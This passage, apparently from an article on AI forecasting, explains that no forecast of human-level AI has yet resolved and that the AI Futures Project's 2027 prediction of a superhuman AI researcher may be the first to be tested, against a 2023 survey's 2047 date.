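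Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field. Nobody can yet say which method of predicting human-level AI works, because the central date of every forecast made by a survey, panel or model in the last twenty years is still in the future. The AI Futures Project's forecast may be the first to be tested. If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, the group's central forecast will have failed, unless governments or companies have deliberately slowed development, an exception the group stated in advance. The central date of the 2023 survey is 2047, so its forecast cannot be tested in this way until then.
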